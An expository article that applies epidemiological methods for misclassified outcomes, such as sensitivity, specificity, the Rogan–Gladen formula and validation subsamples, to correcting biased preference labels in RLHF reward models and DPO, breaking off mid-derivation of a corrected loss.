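# Correcting systematically biased feedback labels when training reward models

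## Preference labels as measurements that can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good, such as how much detail a question deserves. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and records which one they think is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments by scoring each answer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

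Preference labels can be systematically wrong. Hurried raters may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, and if enough of them do, the reward model learns to reward length and the language model produces wordier answers. Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar problem in medical records, which may list a disease the patient does not have or omit one the patient does have. Their terms for these errors and their methods of correcting them also apply to preference data, with some adjustment.

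### From a judgment to a trained model

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and marks a point on a scale to show which is better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice. Developers often reduce the rating to a binary signal before training. This stored judgment, "A is better" or "B is better", is the recorded label, and it omits how sure the rater was and why. The preferred response may also be poor, since both responses can contain errors and the rater then picks the less bad one. In many popular datasets the rater is a strong language model rather than a person, and Lambert notes that GPT-4, for example, favours longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

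The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring A, a lead of 1 for A means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Adding the same amount to every score does not change these probabilities.

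To build a reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. Training then adjusts the whole to lower the average, over all labelled pairs, of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss on a preference pair has no term for whether the rater chose well. It is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. A wrong label can affect training more than a right one, because the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by 2 points, a correct label produces a gradient of size 0.12 and a mistaken label produces one of size 0.88. Developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, which limits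 how far the model can memorise individual odd labels, but it still learns patterns that recur across thousands of pairs.

Next the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the language model to raise

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model).

Drift means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained to maximize that proxy without limit tends to produce answers that read badly despite high scores.

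This trade-off has an exact solution. The best model under it produces each response with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward / β).

If biased labels have inflated a long response's score by 0.5 relative to a short one, the odds of producing the long one rather than the short one rise by a factor of e^(0.5/β), which is about 1.65 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 0.25. A larger β reduces the effect of both this error and whatever the labels got right.

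Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model by running that solution backwards. If a reward determines the best language model, then a language model also implies a reward. For any response, this implied reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

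P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]),

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. Training lowers the negative log of this quantity, on exactly the same labels. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward, only an implicit one. It saves computing and engineering effort, and it leaves a biased label with the same way in.

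### The record, the truth and the exposure

An epidemiologist studying whether a job causes a cancer distinguishes the exposure (the job), the true outcome (whether the person has the cancer) and the recorded outcome (whether the file lists it). *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses X for a patient's true state of health, which is known only when somebody checks, and W for the diagnosis in the patient's electronic record.

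Medical records can differ widely from the truth about who has prostate cancer. *Information bias*, a chapter on method from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), cites a review of autopsies by Bell and colleagues (2015) that found incidental prostate cancer in 5% of men under 30 and 59% of men over 79. A study that relies on diagnoses will often count men with such undiagnosed cancers as healthy.

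In preference data, the recorded label corresponds to the diagnosis in a patient's file. The reference label corresponds to the true outcome, and is the judgment that a better procedure, such as careful expert review, would give on the same pair. A feature of the responses that might sway a rater, such as length, formatting, or agreement with the user, corresponds to the exposure.

A patient either has the exposure or lacks it, but in a pair one response has the feature and the other does not, and the names "A" and "B" are arbitrary. Every pair must therefore be reordered so that the response with the feature comes first. "The first response is better" then corresponds to "the patient has the disease". *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* defines the two standard measures of a diagnosis from a table of recorded against true disease, and both apply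 directly to the reordered pairs. Sensitivity is the share of recorded labels that agree with the reference label among pairs where the reference label favours the first response. Specificity is the same share among pairs where the reference label favours the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 pairs have both labels and that the longer response always comes first.

| | Reference label favours longer | Reference label favours shorter | Total |
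|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label favours longer | 570 | 160 | 730 |
| Recorded label favours shorter | 30 | 240 | 270 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Raters pick the longer response in 570 of the 600 comparisons where it deserves to win, a sensitivity of 95%. They pick the shorter response in 240 of the 400 comparisons where it deserves to win, a specificity of 60%. Most of their errors therefore favor the longer response, as a bias toward length would produce. The longer response deserves to win 60% of the time but wins 73% of the time. A reward model whose only input was which response is longer would score the longer one higher by log(730/270), or 0.99, if trained on the raters' labels, compared with log(600/400), or 0.41, if trained on the reference labels. A real reward model uses much more than length, so its error may differ.

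Rearranging the pairs makes the bias visible in sensitivity and specificity. If the same 1,000 pairs had stayed in random order, with the longer response first in half of them, both rates would have been 81%. The labels would have been just as biased, but each rate would have averaged pairs where the bias raises accuracy with pairs where it lowers accuracy.

### Differential and nondifferential error

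van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the formal definition. Error in a recorded outcome is nondifferential if, for each true state of the outcome, the chance of recording it correctly is the same at every level of the exposure. Otherwise it is differential. They note a broader version that also requires the chance to be the same across other characteristics of the people in the study. Preference data call for the broad version: label error is differential if its rates change with the prompt, the responses or the rater, and nondifferential if they are the same everywhere.

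A medical example is prostate cancer in firefighters, who are probably screened more than the general population they are compared with. Screening finds cancers that would otherwise go undetected, so sensitivity would be higher for firefighters, and their recorded rate of prostate cancer could exceed the general population's even if the job did not raise their risk. IARC says this was an important consideration when its working group rated the evidence for a causal link as limited.

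The length bias in the table has the same structure. Among the pairs in random order whose reference label favours the first response, the recorded label is correct 95% of the time when that response is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. This is differential error with length as the exposure, because the chance of a correct label depends on length.

Suppose instead that the raters make the same number of mistakes but spread them evenly, so that 19% of labels are wrong whichever response is longer. The longer response would then win 562 of the 1,000 pairs instead of the 600 it should win, and its lead in score would shrink from 0.41 to 0.25. Both sets of raters agree with the reference label on 81% of pairs. A developer therefore cannot tell from the overall agreement rate, the figure that dataset builders most naturally quote, whether the labels understate the value of a feature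 or more than double it.

In medicine, too, nondifferential error in a yes-or-no outcome biases an estimate toward "no effect" on average, while differential error can bias it in either direction. A medical record can have unequal sensitivity and specificity and still be nondifferential. For example, IARC puts the detection of high-grade prostate tumours at first diagnosis at 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and the error is nondifferential with respect to night work as long as both figures are the same for night workers and day workers. In pairs arranged by a feature, however, a gap between sensitivity and specificity indicates that errors depend on the feature, at least if raters do not also favour whichever response appears first on the screen.

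Some training methods already allow for wrong labels. Conservative DPO, for example, assumes that a fixed percentage of labels are wrong. This assumption is nondifferential, so it suits misclicks but doesn't account for errors that depend on response length.

### Why more labels leave the bias in place

A larger sample brings an estimate closer to the value it would reach with unlimited data, but if the measurement is biased, that value is wrong. Van Smeden and colleagues set out to correct five myths, the first of which is that a large number of observations can make up for measurement error.

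In the table, the recorded figure is 73% and the true figure is 60%. With 25 pairs, the 95% margin of error around the recorded figure is about 17 percentage points, so the true figure lies inside it. With 10,000 pairs, the margin falls below one point, which makes the estimate look precise even though it is still 13 points too high.

Collecting more data helps with random error, unlike systematic error. Van Smeden and colleagues report that when a measurement is very unreliable, making up for the lost precision can take 50 or more times as many observations.

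Collecting several labels on each pair helps less when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the shorter response is better in 400 pairs, and each rater labels 60% of them correctly. If three raters err independently, the accuracy of their majority vote rises modestly, to about 65%. But if all three mislabel the same 160 pairs, because the longer response is smoothly written and its flaw is hard to spot, the majority vote contains the same 160 errors. A bias is by definition something that raters tend to share, so voting helps less against bias than against independent errors.

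### Choosing what counts as the reference

Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a validation subsample, a part of the data with both recorded and reference labels. In health research, the reference label often comes from a person reading the patient's whole chart, which is slow, so relatively few patients get one. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* shows how a small sample can make the estimates imprecise. If 2% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them, and even if the record catches nine of the ten, the confidence interval for sensitivity starts near 60%. Researchers can narrow the interval by sampling extra patients whom the record lists as having the disease. Preference data can have the same problem when, for example, the shorter response is seldom the better one. Uneven sampling does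 not bias the estimates if researchers know each pair's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

The subsample can also come from a different population. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* explains that a hospital may borrow error rates from another group of patients if the two groups are exchangeable, meaning alike in whatever affects the error. This condition is hard to meet for preference labels. For example, a developer can learn little about how often the public misjudges medical advice from the error rates of paid raters judging code.

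Reference labels are harder to define for preferences than in medicine, because there is no equivalent of a medical chart to settle which answer is better. Whoever builds the subsample has to choose a procedure for labeling it. An expert in the subject could review both responses, the original rater could take more time, or someone could check every factual claim first. These procedures will sometimes produce different labels. For example, fact-checking exposes an invented citation but doesn't show whether the tone suits a grieving user.

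The chosen procedure can also share the bias it is meant to reveal. IARC warns of this problem in diet studies that check a questionnaire against people's recall of what they ate in the past 24 hours. Both rely on self-report, so their errors are often correlated, which biases the estimated correction. Likewise, experts who also prefer long answers would confirm many of the 160 mistaken labels in the table, making the specificity look higher than it is.

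Raters can also disagree about a pair without either being wrong. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and readers can prefer either result. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2025) treat feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the human (what the person knows, how tired they are), the interface and the model, but they grant that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste. If two raters take their time reading both poems and still disagree, they differ in taste, and neither label is an error. But a rater who picks an answer because of its citation, and would switch after learning that the citation is invented, has made an error.

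A 70–30 split in preference labels can come from raters with different tastes, from raters who would all agree on reflection but mislabel 30% of the time, or from raters with no stable preference to record. The labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Treating differences in taste as a 30% error rate would turn the split into unanimity and train the reward model as if the minority's preference did not exist. Asking the same raters again, with more time and the facts checked, can help distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, since the mistakes should mostly disappear and the differences should remain.

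## How epidemiologists correct a misrecorded outcome

A researcher who knows how often medical records are wrong can use the share of patients recorded as ill to estimate the share who really are. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula for this correction in 1978. The arithmetic is easy, and the main difficulty is finding error rates that are right for the people in the study.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

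Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula from the two ways a patient can end up on the list. Ill patients get there when the record catches them, and healthy patients when the record is wrong about them:

recorded share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

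recorded share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false positives that would appear if nobody were ill, and the denominator rescales what is left. In the earlier example of 1,000 response pairs, raters chose the longer response 73% of the time, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The formula gives 0.33 / 0.55, or 60%, which necessarily matches the true figure because the error rates come from the same pairs.

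Real studies usually have to estimate the rates from a small sample. Edwards and colleagues use a survey in East African border areas, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%. A separate validation study had compared the rapid test with a laboratory assay. The rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections, a sensitivity of 94.1%, and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people, a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is

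(0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1) = 0.024,

or 2.4%, less than half the recorded figure.

That correction depends heavily on one false positive. If the rapid test had been negative for all 32 uninfected people, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%, and if it had been positive for two of them, the formula would return a negative number. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval, which relies on a normal approximation, performs poorly, and that the other standard intervals it compares treat the error rates as known exactly. One alternative is to resample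 both the survey and the validation data many times and measure how much the estimate varies.

### Why the estimate can become unstable

Even when the error rates are known exactly, the correction divides the standard error of the recorded share by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This increases the standard error by about 10% when the denominator is 0.91, as in the HIV survey, and by about 80% when it is 0.55, as in the length example. A denominator of 0.1 makes the standard error ten times as large.

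Suppose raters have a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, which is barely better than chance. The formula then corrects a recorded share of 52% to 40%, and a recorded share of 53% to 60%. If sensitivity also falls to 50%, the denominator is zero and the formula fails. The raters then choose the first response half the time whichever response is better, so their choices carry no information about the true share. Raters who do clearly worse than chance are easier to correct than raters near chance, because the denominator is negative but far from zero.

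If a record does better than chance, the recorded share must lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, apart from sampling error. A recorded share outside that range gives a corrected share below 0% or above 100%, which often means that the researcher took the error rates from people who differ from those in the study.

### Comparing two groups

Most medical studies compare groups, and if the error rates differ between them, each group needs its own sensitivity and specificity. Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, simulated a common design that compares the odds of a positive result between vaccinated and unvaccinated people who sought a test. An odds ratio of 0.1 means vaccination cuts the odds of infection by 90%. Each simulated study had 10,000 people, 70% of them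 vaccinated, and an infection rate of 20% among the unvaccinated. They ran 16 scenarios 1,000 times each.

Small differences in sensitivity could reverse the direction of the bias. With no false positives, a test that detected 97.5% of infections in the vaccinated and 92.5% in the unvaccinated gave odds ratios typically 9% too high, so the vaccine looked less effective than it was. Swapping the two sensitivities gave odds ratios 4% too low, so the vaccine looked more effective than it was.

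Lowering specificity from 100% to 99% biased the estimates more, making the vaccine look less effective than it was in every scenario, with odds ratios typically 8% to 38% too high. Specificity usually matters more than sensitivity when the outcome is rare. If the true odds ratio is 0.1, only about 2.4% of the vaccinated are infected, and a 1% false-positive rate among the rest adds almost one percentage point to the recorded infection rate.

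A study of this kind yields only two recorded shares, one per group. Eusebi and colleagues point out that it has four unknowns even if the error rates are the same in both groups: two true shares, a sensitivity and a specificity. If the error rates differ, it has six. Testing more people does not supply the missing information, which has to come from earlier studies or a validation subsample.

### Regression with a validation subsample

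Correcting group by group becomes impractical when a study also adjusts for age, sex and medical history, because few patients share any one combination. Researchers use regression instead, and they can use a validation subsample to model the error rates, estimate predictive values or impute the true outcome.

The likelihood method fits two models together. One predicts each person's probability π of truly having the disease from the exposure and other characteristics. The other predicts sensitivity and specificity, which may depend on the same characteristics. Together they give the probability that the record lists this person as ill:

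P(recorded as ill) = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

This is the Rogan–Gladen equation applied to one person. The likelihood includes the joint probability of the true and recorded outcomes for each person in the validation subsample, and the probability of the recorded outcome alone for everyone else. The software searches for the coefficients that make all these observations most probable. To allow for differential error, the researcher adds the exposure to the model of the error rates.

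When the error rates are already known, ordinary logistic regression can also correct a misrecorded outcome. *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome* (Luan, Pan and colleagues, 2005) describes a procedure by Magder and Hughes that enters each person twice, once as ill and once as healthy, and weights each entry by its current estimated probability. The regression produces new estimates, which are used to update the weights, and the process repeats until the estimates converge.

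Predictive values start from the record instead of the truth. The positive predictive value is the chance that a patient recorded as ill is ill, and the negative predictive value is the chance that a patient recorded as healthy is healthy. In the length example, the longer response deserved to win in 570 of the 730 pairs where raters chose it, or 78%, and in 30 of the 270 pairs where they did not, or 11%. The true share is then

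0.78 × 0.73 + 0.11 × 0.27 = 0.60.

This calculation avoids dividing by a small number, which can make the result unstable. In *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data*, Tang, Lyles and colleagues (2013) show that if the error model is fully general, the likelihood method gives the same answer whether it uses error rates or predictive values. They also show that the version with predictive values can be solved without a numerical search.

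Multiple imputation treats the true outcome as missing data for everyone outside the subsample. Edwards (2013), in *Methods to account for outcome misclassification in epidemiology*, carries it out as follows:

1. In the validation subsample, fit a logistic regression that predicts the true outcome from the recorded outcome, the exposure and other characteristics.
2. Draw a set of coefficients at random from their estimated distribution, to reflect uncertainty about that relationship.
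3. Use these coefficients to calculate each unchecked person's probability of having the disease, and assign the disease at random with that probability. People in the subsample keep their reference outcome.
4. Fit the regression of interest to the completed data.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 40 completed datasets in all. Average the log odds ratios, and add the variation between datasets to the ordinary sampling variance.

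Edwards compared these approaches using data from the Herpetic Eye Disease Study, which gave participants either the antiviral drug acyclovir or a placebo for a year. For 308 participants, the study had both weekly symptom diaries and examinations by an ophthalmologist, which served as the reference. The diaries caught only 46% of diagnosed recurrences in the acyclovir group and 32% in the placebo group, with a specificity of about 90% in both. Edwards kept the diagnoses of 91 randomly chosen participants, set the rest aside, and tried to recover the result that the full set of diagnoses had given.

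| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for all 308 | 0.62 | 0.35–1.09 |
| Diaries for all 308, uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.47–1.73 |
| Diagnoses for the 91 only | 0.57 | 0.20–1.59 |
| Likelihood, same error rates in both groups | 0.62 | 0.26–1.53 |
| Likelihood, separate error rates | 0.59 | 0.22–1.55 |
| Imputation, same error rates in both groups | 0.60 | 0.24–1.51 |
| Imputation, separate error rates | 0.62 | 0.24–1.61 |

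Measuring recurrence from the diaries removed most of the drug's apparent benefit, and every correction restored it. But the corrected intervals are only slightly narrower than the interval from the 91 diagnoses alone, because the other 217 diaries were poor indicators of who had a recurrence.

One trial could give good estimates by luck, so Edwards also simulated 10,000 studies for each of 15 combinations of error rates and sample sizes. In studies of 1,000 people with 300 checked, imputation and direct likelihood left almost no bias. Their advantage over using only the checked people depended on the quality of the record. With a sensitivity of 90%, the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) was 0.06 for both corrections and 0.10 for the checked subgroup. With a sensitivity of 30%, the figures were 0.09 and 0.10.

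Checking only 100 people changed the ranking of the methods. At 90% sensitivity, the mean squared error was 0.27 for imputation and 0.33 for direct likelihood, compared with 0.08 for the uncorrected analysis. The corrections still removed most of the bias, but they added enough variance to increase the total error. However, the uncorrected analysis's 95% intervals contained the true value only 62% of the time.

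### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Nondifferential error tends to shrink an association, so correcting for it enlarges the association. If differential error has already exaggerated the association, this correction exaggerates it further.

In the length example, a developer who knew only that raters agree with the reference label on 81% of pairs might assume that sensitivity and specificity are both 81%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then turn the recorded 73% into 0.54 / 0.62, or 87%. The true share is 60%, so the correction would roughly double the error.

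Tang and colleagues found the same problem in the HIV Epidemiology Research Study, which followed women who had HIV or were at risk of it. They asked how strongly two genital infections, bacterial vaginosis and trichomoniasis, occurred together in 916 of these women. Each woman had a cheap test and a better laboratory test for each infection. The laboratory tests gave an odds ratio of 3.13, and the cheap tests gave 4.65.

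The researchers then drew 229 women at random as a validation subsample and used only the cheap tests for the other 687. A correction that assumed nondifferential error gave an estimate of 4.84, further from the laboratory result than the uncorrected estimate. Letting each test's error rates depend on whether the woman truly had the other infection brought the estimate down to 3.48. Also letting the two tests' errors depend on each other brought it to 3.24.

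The estimated error rates explain why the cheap tests exaggerated the link. The clinical examination wrongly reported vaginosis in 18% of women with only trichomoniasis, compared with 5% of women with neither infection. Among women with both infections, the cheap trichomoniasis test was positive in 47% of those whose vaginosis the examination had detected and 21% of those whose vaginosis it had missed. Positive results therefore clustered in the same women for reasons other than the infections.

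The interval around 3.24 runs from 1.14 to 5.35, which includes the bad correction, so this one sample isn't enough to show which correction is better. Tang and colleagues therefore simulated 500 datasets with similar error rates and a true log odds ratio of 1.14. The estimates averaged 1.42 without correction, 1.58 with the nondifferential correction, and 1.16 with the most general model. The nondifferential correction made the average estimate worse here, but it can also help. In another of their simulations, the true value was −1.10, the uncorrected average was 0.82, and the nondifferential correction averaged −0.62, which at least had the right sign. A researcher without validation data has no good way to know whether the correction will help or hurt.

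Luan and colleagues studied a simpler case, with errors only in the outcome. A telephone survey asked farm households about injuries, and a validation study of 1,042 people compared such reports with medical records. Sensitivity was 69% and specificity 98%, but false reports of injury were more common for people who worked longer hours on the farm. In simulated surveys of 1,000 people, the true coefficient for hours of work was 0.288. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.361, and a correction that assumed constant error rates averaged 0.603. A correction that let specificity vary with hours and with who answered the telephone averaged 0.245.

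That last correction had the smallest bias but a larger mean squared error than no correction (0.043 compared with 0.026), because its estimates varied more from one simulated survey to the next. A larger sample reduces variance but not bias, so correcting is more worthwhile in large datasets, provided the error model is right. Tang and colleagues recommend the most general error model whenever the validation subsample is large enough to support it. In their simulations, that model was only slightly less precise even when a simpler one was true.

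### Which quantities carry over to a new population

Sensitivity and specificity describe the recording process, so they can carry over to a population where the disease is more or less common, as long as recording works the same way there. Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, raters who choose the longer response are right 78% of the time if the longer response is better in 60% of comparisons, but only about half the time if it is better in 30%.

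Ordinary imputation has the same limitation, because its prediction model contains the predictive values. Edwards, Cole and Fox (2020), in *Flexibly Accounting for Exposure Misclassification with External Validation Data*, reformulated imputation so that it can use validation data from outside the study. Imputing from another dataset works better when both samples come from the same population. *Combining self-reported and objectively measured survey data to improve hypertension prevalence estimates* corrected self-reports in one Portuguese national survey with measurements from another. The self-reports understated hypertension most among men, older people and people with less education, so a correction that ignored these characteristics would have missed much of the error.

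The recording process can vary from place to place. Edwards reports that the sensitivity of death certificates for lung cancer was 62% among survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan, 86% among asbestos workers and 89% in a study at the Mayo Clinic.

The choice of borrowed rates can matter a great deal even when the correction looks small. In a Canadian study that Eusebi and colleagues reanalysed, 57 of 3,874 vaccinated people (1.5%) tested positive. Pooled studies from early in the pandemic, mostly of hospital patients, put the test's sensitivity at 68% and its specificity at 99%, which gave an estimated vaccine effectiveness of about 97%. Danish surveillance data put sensitivity at 95.7% and specificity at 99.9%, which gave about 93%. The first estimate implies roughly half as much remaining risk as the second. A false-positive rate of 1% would account for about two-thirds of the 57 positive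 tests, while a rate of 0.1% would account for only about four.

Error rates can differ within a single dataset too. *From Alarms to Probabilities* puts the false-positive rate of people who review machine recordings for faults, a task much like labelling preferences, at 5–10% for groups of recordings with clear sounds and 15–30% for a group with many borderline cases. In a blind test on the hardest recordings, the rate was 58%. The correction therefore applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group separately.

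However, ignoring such differences can be harmless when estimating an overall prevalence. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) simulated five patterns of error in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?* They compared a simple correction, which used the same error rates for every patient, with one that let the rates vary by a patient characteristic. The simple correction had little bias when the validation data were a simple random sample of the target population, whether or not the error was differential. Such a sample contains each kind of patient in about the same proportion as the population, so its average sensitivity and specificity are the right ones to use in the formula.

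Suppose that half of the pairs in the length example concern code and half concern medical advice, and that the longer response should win 60% of the time in both. Sensitivity is 95% for both, but specificity is 90% for code and 30% for medical advice. A random validation subsample would give an average specificity of 60%, and the formula would correctly adjust the overall 73% to 60%. If the subsample contained only code pairs, the formula would instead give 74%.

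Even error rates estimated from the random subsample give wrong results within each topic. Raters chose the longer response in 61% of the code pairs and 85% of the medical pairs. Applying the average error rates would change these shares to 38% and 82%, when both should be 60%. A reward model scores responses to particular prompts, so a correct overall share is of limited use for training one.

### Choosing which records to check

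The simplest design is to draw pairs at random from the dataset. Every pair then has the same chance of selection, so researchers can estimate error rates and predictive values from the subsample without weighting. To get enough of the rare kinds of pairs, they can instead divide the dataset into strata, for example by recorded label and topic, and draw more heavily from some, as long as they record each stratum's probability of selection.

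Those probabilities are easy to forget, and leaving them out biases the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a developer checks 100 of the 730 pairs where raters chose the longer response and 100 of the 270 where they chose the shorter one. The longer response deserves to win in about 78 of the first 100 and 11 of the second. Counting the 200 checked pairs without weights gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 80%, instead of 95% and 60%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would then put the true share at 78%. Weighting each checked pair by the number of pairs it represents, 7.3 in the first group and 2.7 in the second, gives the correct rates. The predictive values need no weights here, because the developer sampled separately within each recorded label. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* found a related problem in simulations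 of stratified surveys, where analyses that ignored the sampling design were highly biased under differential error.

The choice of which records to check may depend on the recorded label and on characteristics that the analysis includes, but it must not otherwise depend on the true outcome. A hospital that checks only the charts a doctor has already questioned will overestimate its error rate, and one that checks only patients with complete charts may underestimate it. A developer would make the same mistake by sending experts only the pairs that users complained about and treating the results as typical.

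The main dataset can be selective as well. *Adjusting for outcome misclassification* notes that the basic formulas fail in case-control studies, which recruit a much larger fraction of people with a disease than of people without it. Surveys have a similar problem if illness affects who takes part. Tang and colleagues add that when a study oversamples people recorded as ill, an internal validation subsample still gives a valid odds ratio if outcome errors are nondifferential, but not if they are differential.

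Finally, the subsample needs enough records from each group that may have its own error rate. Only 14 of the 91 people in Edwards's herpes subsample had reported a recurrence, and dividing those 14 by treatment and diagnosis left groups of three or four. Edwards had to use a statistical adjustment to keep the imputation model from producing infinite coefficients. A preference dataset with a separate error rate for each combination of topic, length difference and rater type would have the same problem unless its builders deliberately checked more pairs from the rare combinations.

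## What theory says about biased labels in reward learning

A correction based on pooled error rates can get a dataset's overall share right but each topic's share wrong, as in the earlier example of code and medical advice. A reward model trained with it learns the wrong preference on each topic, and the language model's answers change to match.

### A correct average of two wrong results

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions and 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice. Each pair has a longer and a shorter response, and the reference label favours the longer one in half the pairs of each type. On factual questions, raters agree with the reference label 95% of the time, both when it favours the longer response (sensitivity) and when it favours the shorter one (specificity). On advice, their sensitivity is also 95%, but their specificity is only 65%. They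 therefore pick the longer response in 500 factual pairs and 650 advice pairs.

A developer who checks a random subsample without separating the topics will find a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and can put these pooled rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| | Factual | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins, reference labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Longer response wins, recorded labels | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
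| Corrected with each context's own rates | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the pooled rates | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The pooled correction gives the right share for the dataset as a whole but is 10 points off in each context. On factual questions, where the recorded share was already correct, it introduces an error.

A simple reward model might use only the topic and which response is longer. Trained on the raw labels, it scores long and short responses the same on factual questions, but scores the longer response 0.62 higher on advice. After the pooled correction, it scores the longer response 0.41 lower on factual questions and 0.41 higher on advice. These errors do not cancel when developers train a language model, because training shifts the odds between responses to the same prompt. With a drift penalty β of 0.25, the odds of a long answer rather than a short one fall by a factor of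 five on factual questions and rise by the same factor on advice.

The same problem can recur within a context. "Advice" might combine medical questions, where length badly misleads raters, with career questions, where it does not. A neural reward model takes the whole prompt as input and can learn different scores for the two, so an error rate that is right for advice on average would be wrong for both. The correction has to be right within every group that the reward model can distinguish and that has a different error rate.

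### A training loss for known error rates

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a proportion, but a reward model learns from individual pairs, so the equivalent for training is a loss that may be wrong on any one pair but on average equals the loss that correct labels would give.

Let d be the first response's score minus the second's. With a correct label, the loss is ℓ₁ = −log σ(d) if the first response wins and ℓ₂ = −log σ(−d) if the second wins. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out the correction for the simplest kind of error, in which every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped, in either direction. Their loss, known as robust DPO, is

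[(1 − ε) × (loss on the recorded label) − ε × (loss on the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why it works, take a pair whose reference label favours the first response. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is also "first", and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ₁ − εℓ₂] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the recorded label is "second", and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ₂ − εℓ₁] / (1 − 2ε). In the average of the two, the ℓ₂ terms cancel, which leaves

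[(1 − ε)² − ε²] × ℓ₁ / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ₁.

This is the loss the pair would have had with a correct label.

Conservative DPO uses almost the same expression, but adds the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it. In the earlier example with evenly spread mistakes, 19% of labels were wrong and the longer response's lead shrank from 0.41 to 0.25. Conservative DPO with ε set to 19% would shrink it further, to 0.15, while robust DPO would restore it to 0.41. Conservative DPO makes the model less confident in its labels, which helps against overfitting but doesn't recover the preference that the errors weakened.

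The correction increases variance. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for language models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on their parameters, reaching a given accuracy takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as it would with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. A flip rate of 19% requires 2.6 times as many pairs, and 40% requires 25 times as many. They also showed that the same loss applies to a separate reward model.

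Correcting a directional bias, such as a length bias, requires separate flip rates for the two kinds of mistake. A single rate can make the bias worse. The raters in the example mislabel 20% of the advice pairs, and robust DPO with ε set to 20% would move the recorded share from 65% to 75%, when the reference share is 50%.

Natarajan and colleagues solved that problem for ordinary classifiers in 2013. In a preference dataset, with each pair arranged so that the response with the feature comes first, the task is to find a loss L₁ to use when the recorded label is "first" and a loss L₂ to use when it is "second". They have to average out to the clean loss whichever response deserves to win:

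sensitivity × L₁ + (1 − sensitivity) × L₂ = ℓ₁

(1 − specificity) × L₁ + specificity × L₂ = ℓ₂.

Solving the two equations gives

L₁ = [specificity × ℓ₁ − (1 − sensitivity) × ℓ₂] / J

L₂ = [sensitivity × ℓ₂ − (1 − specificity) × ℓ₁] / J,

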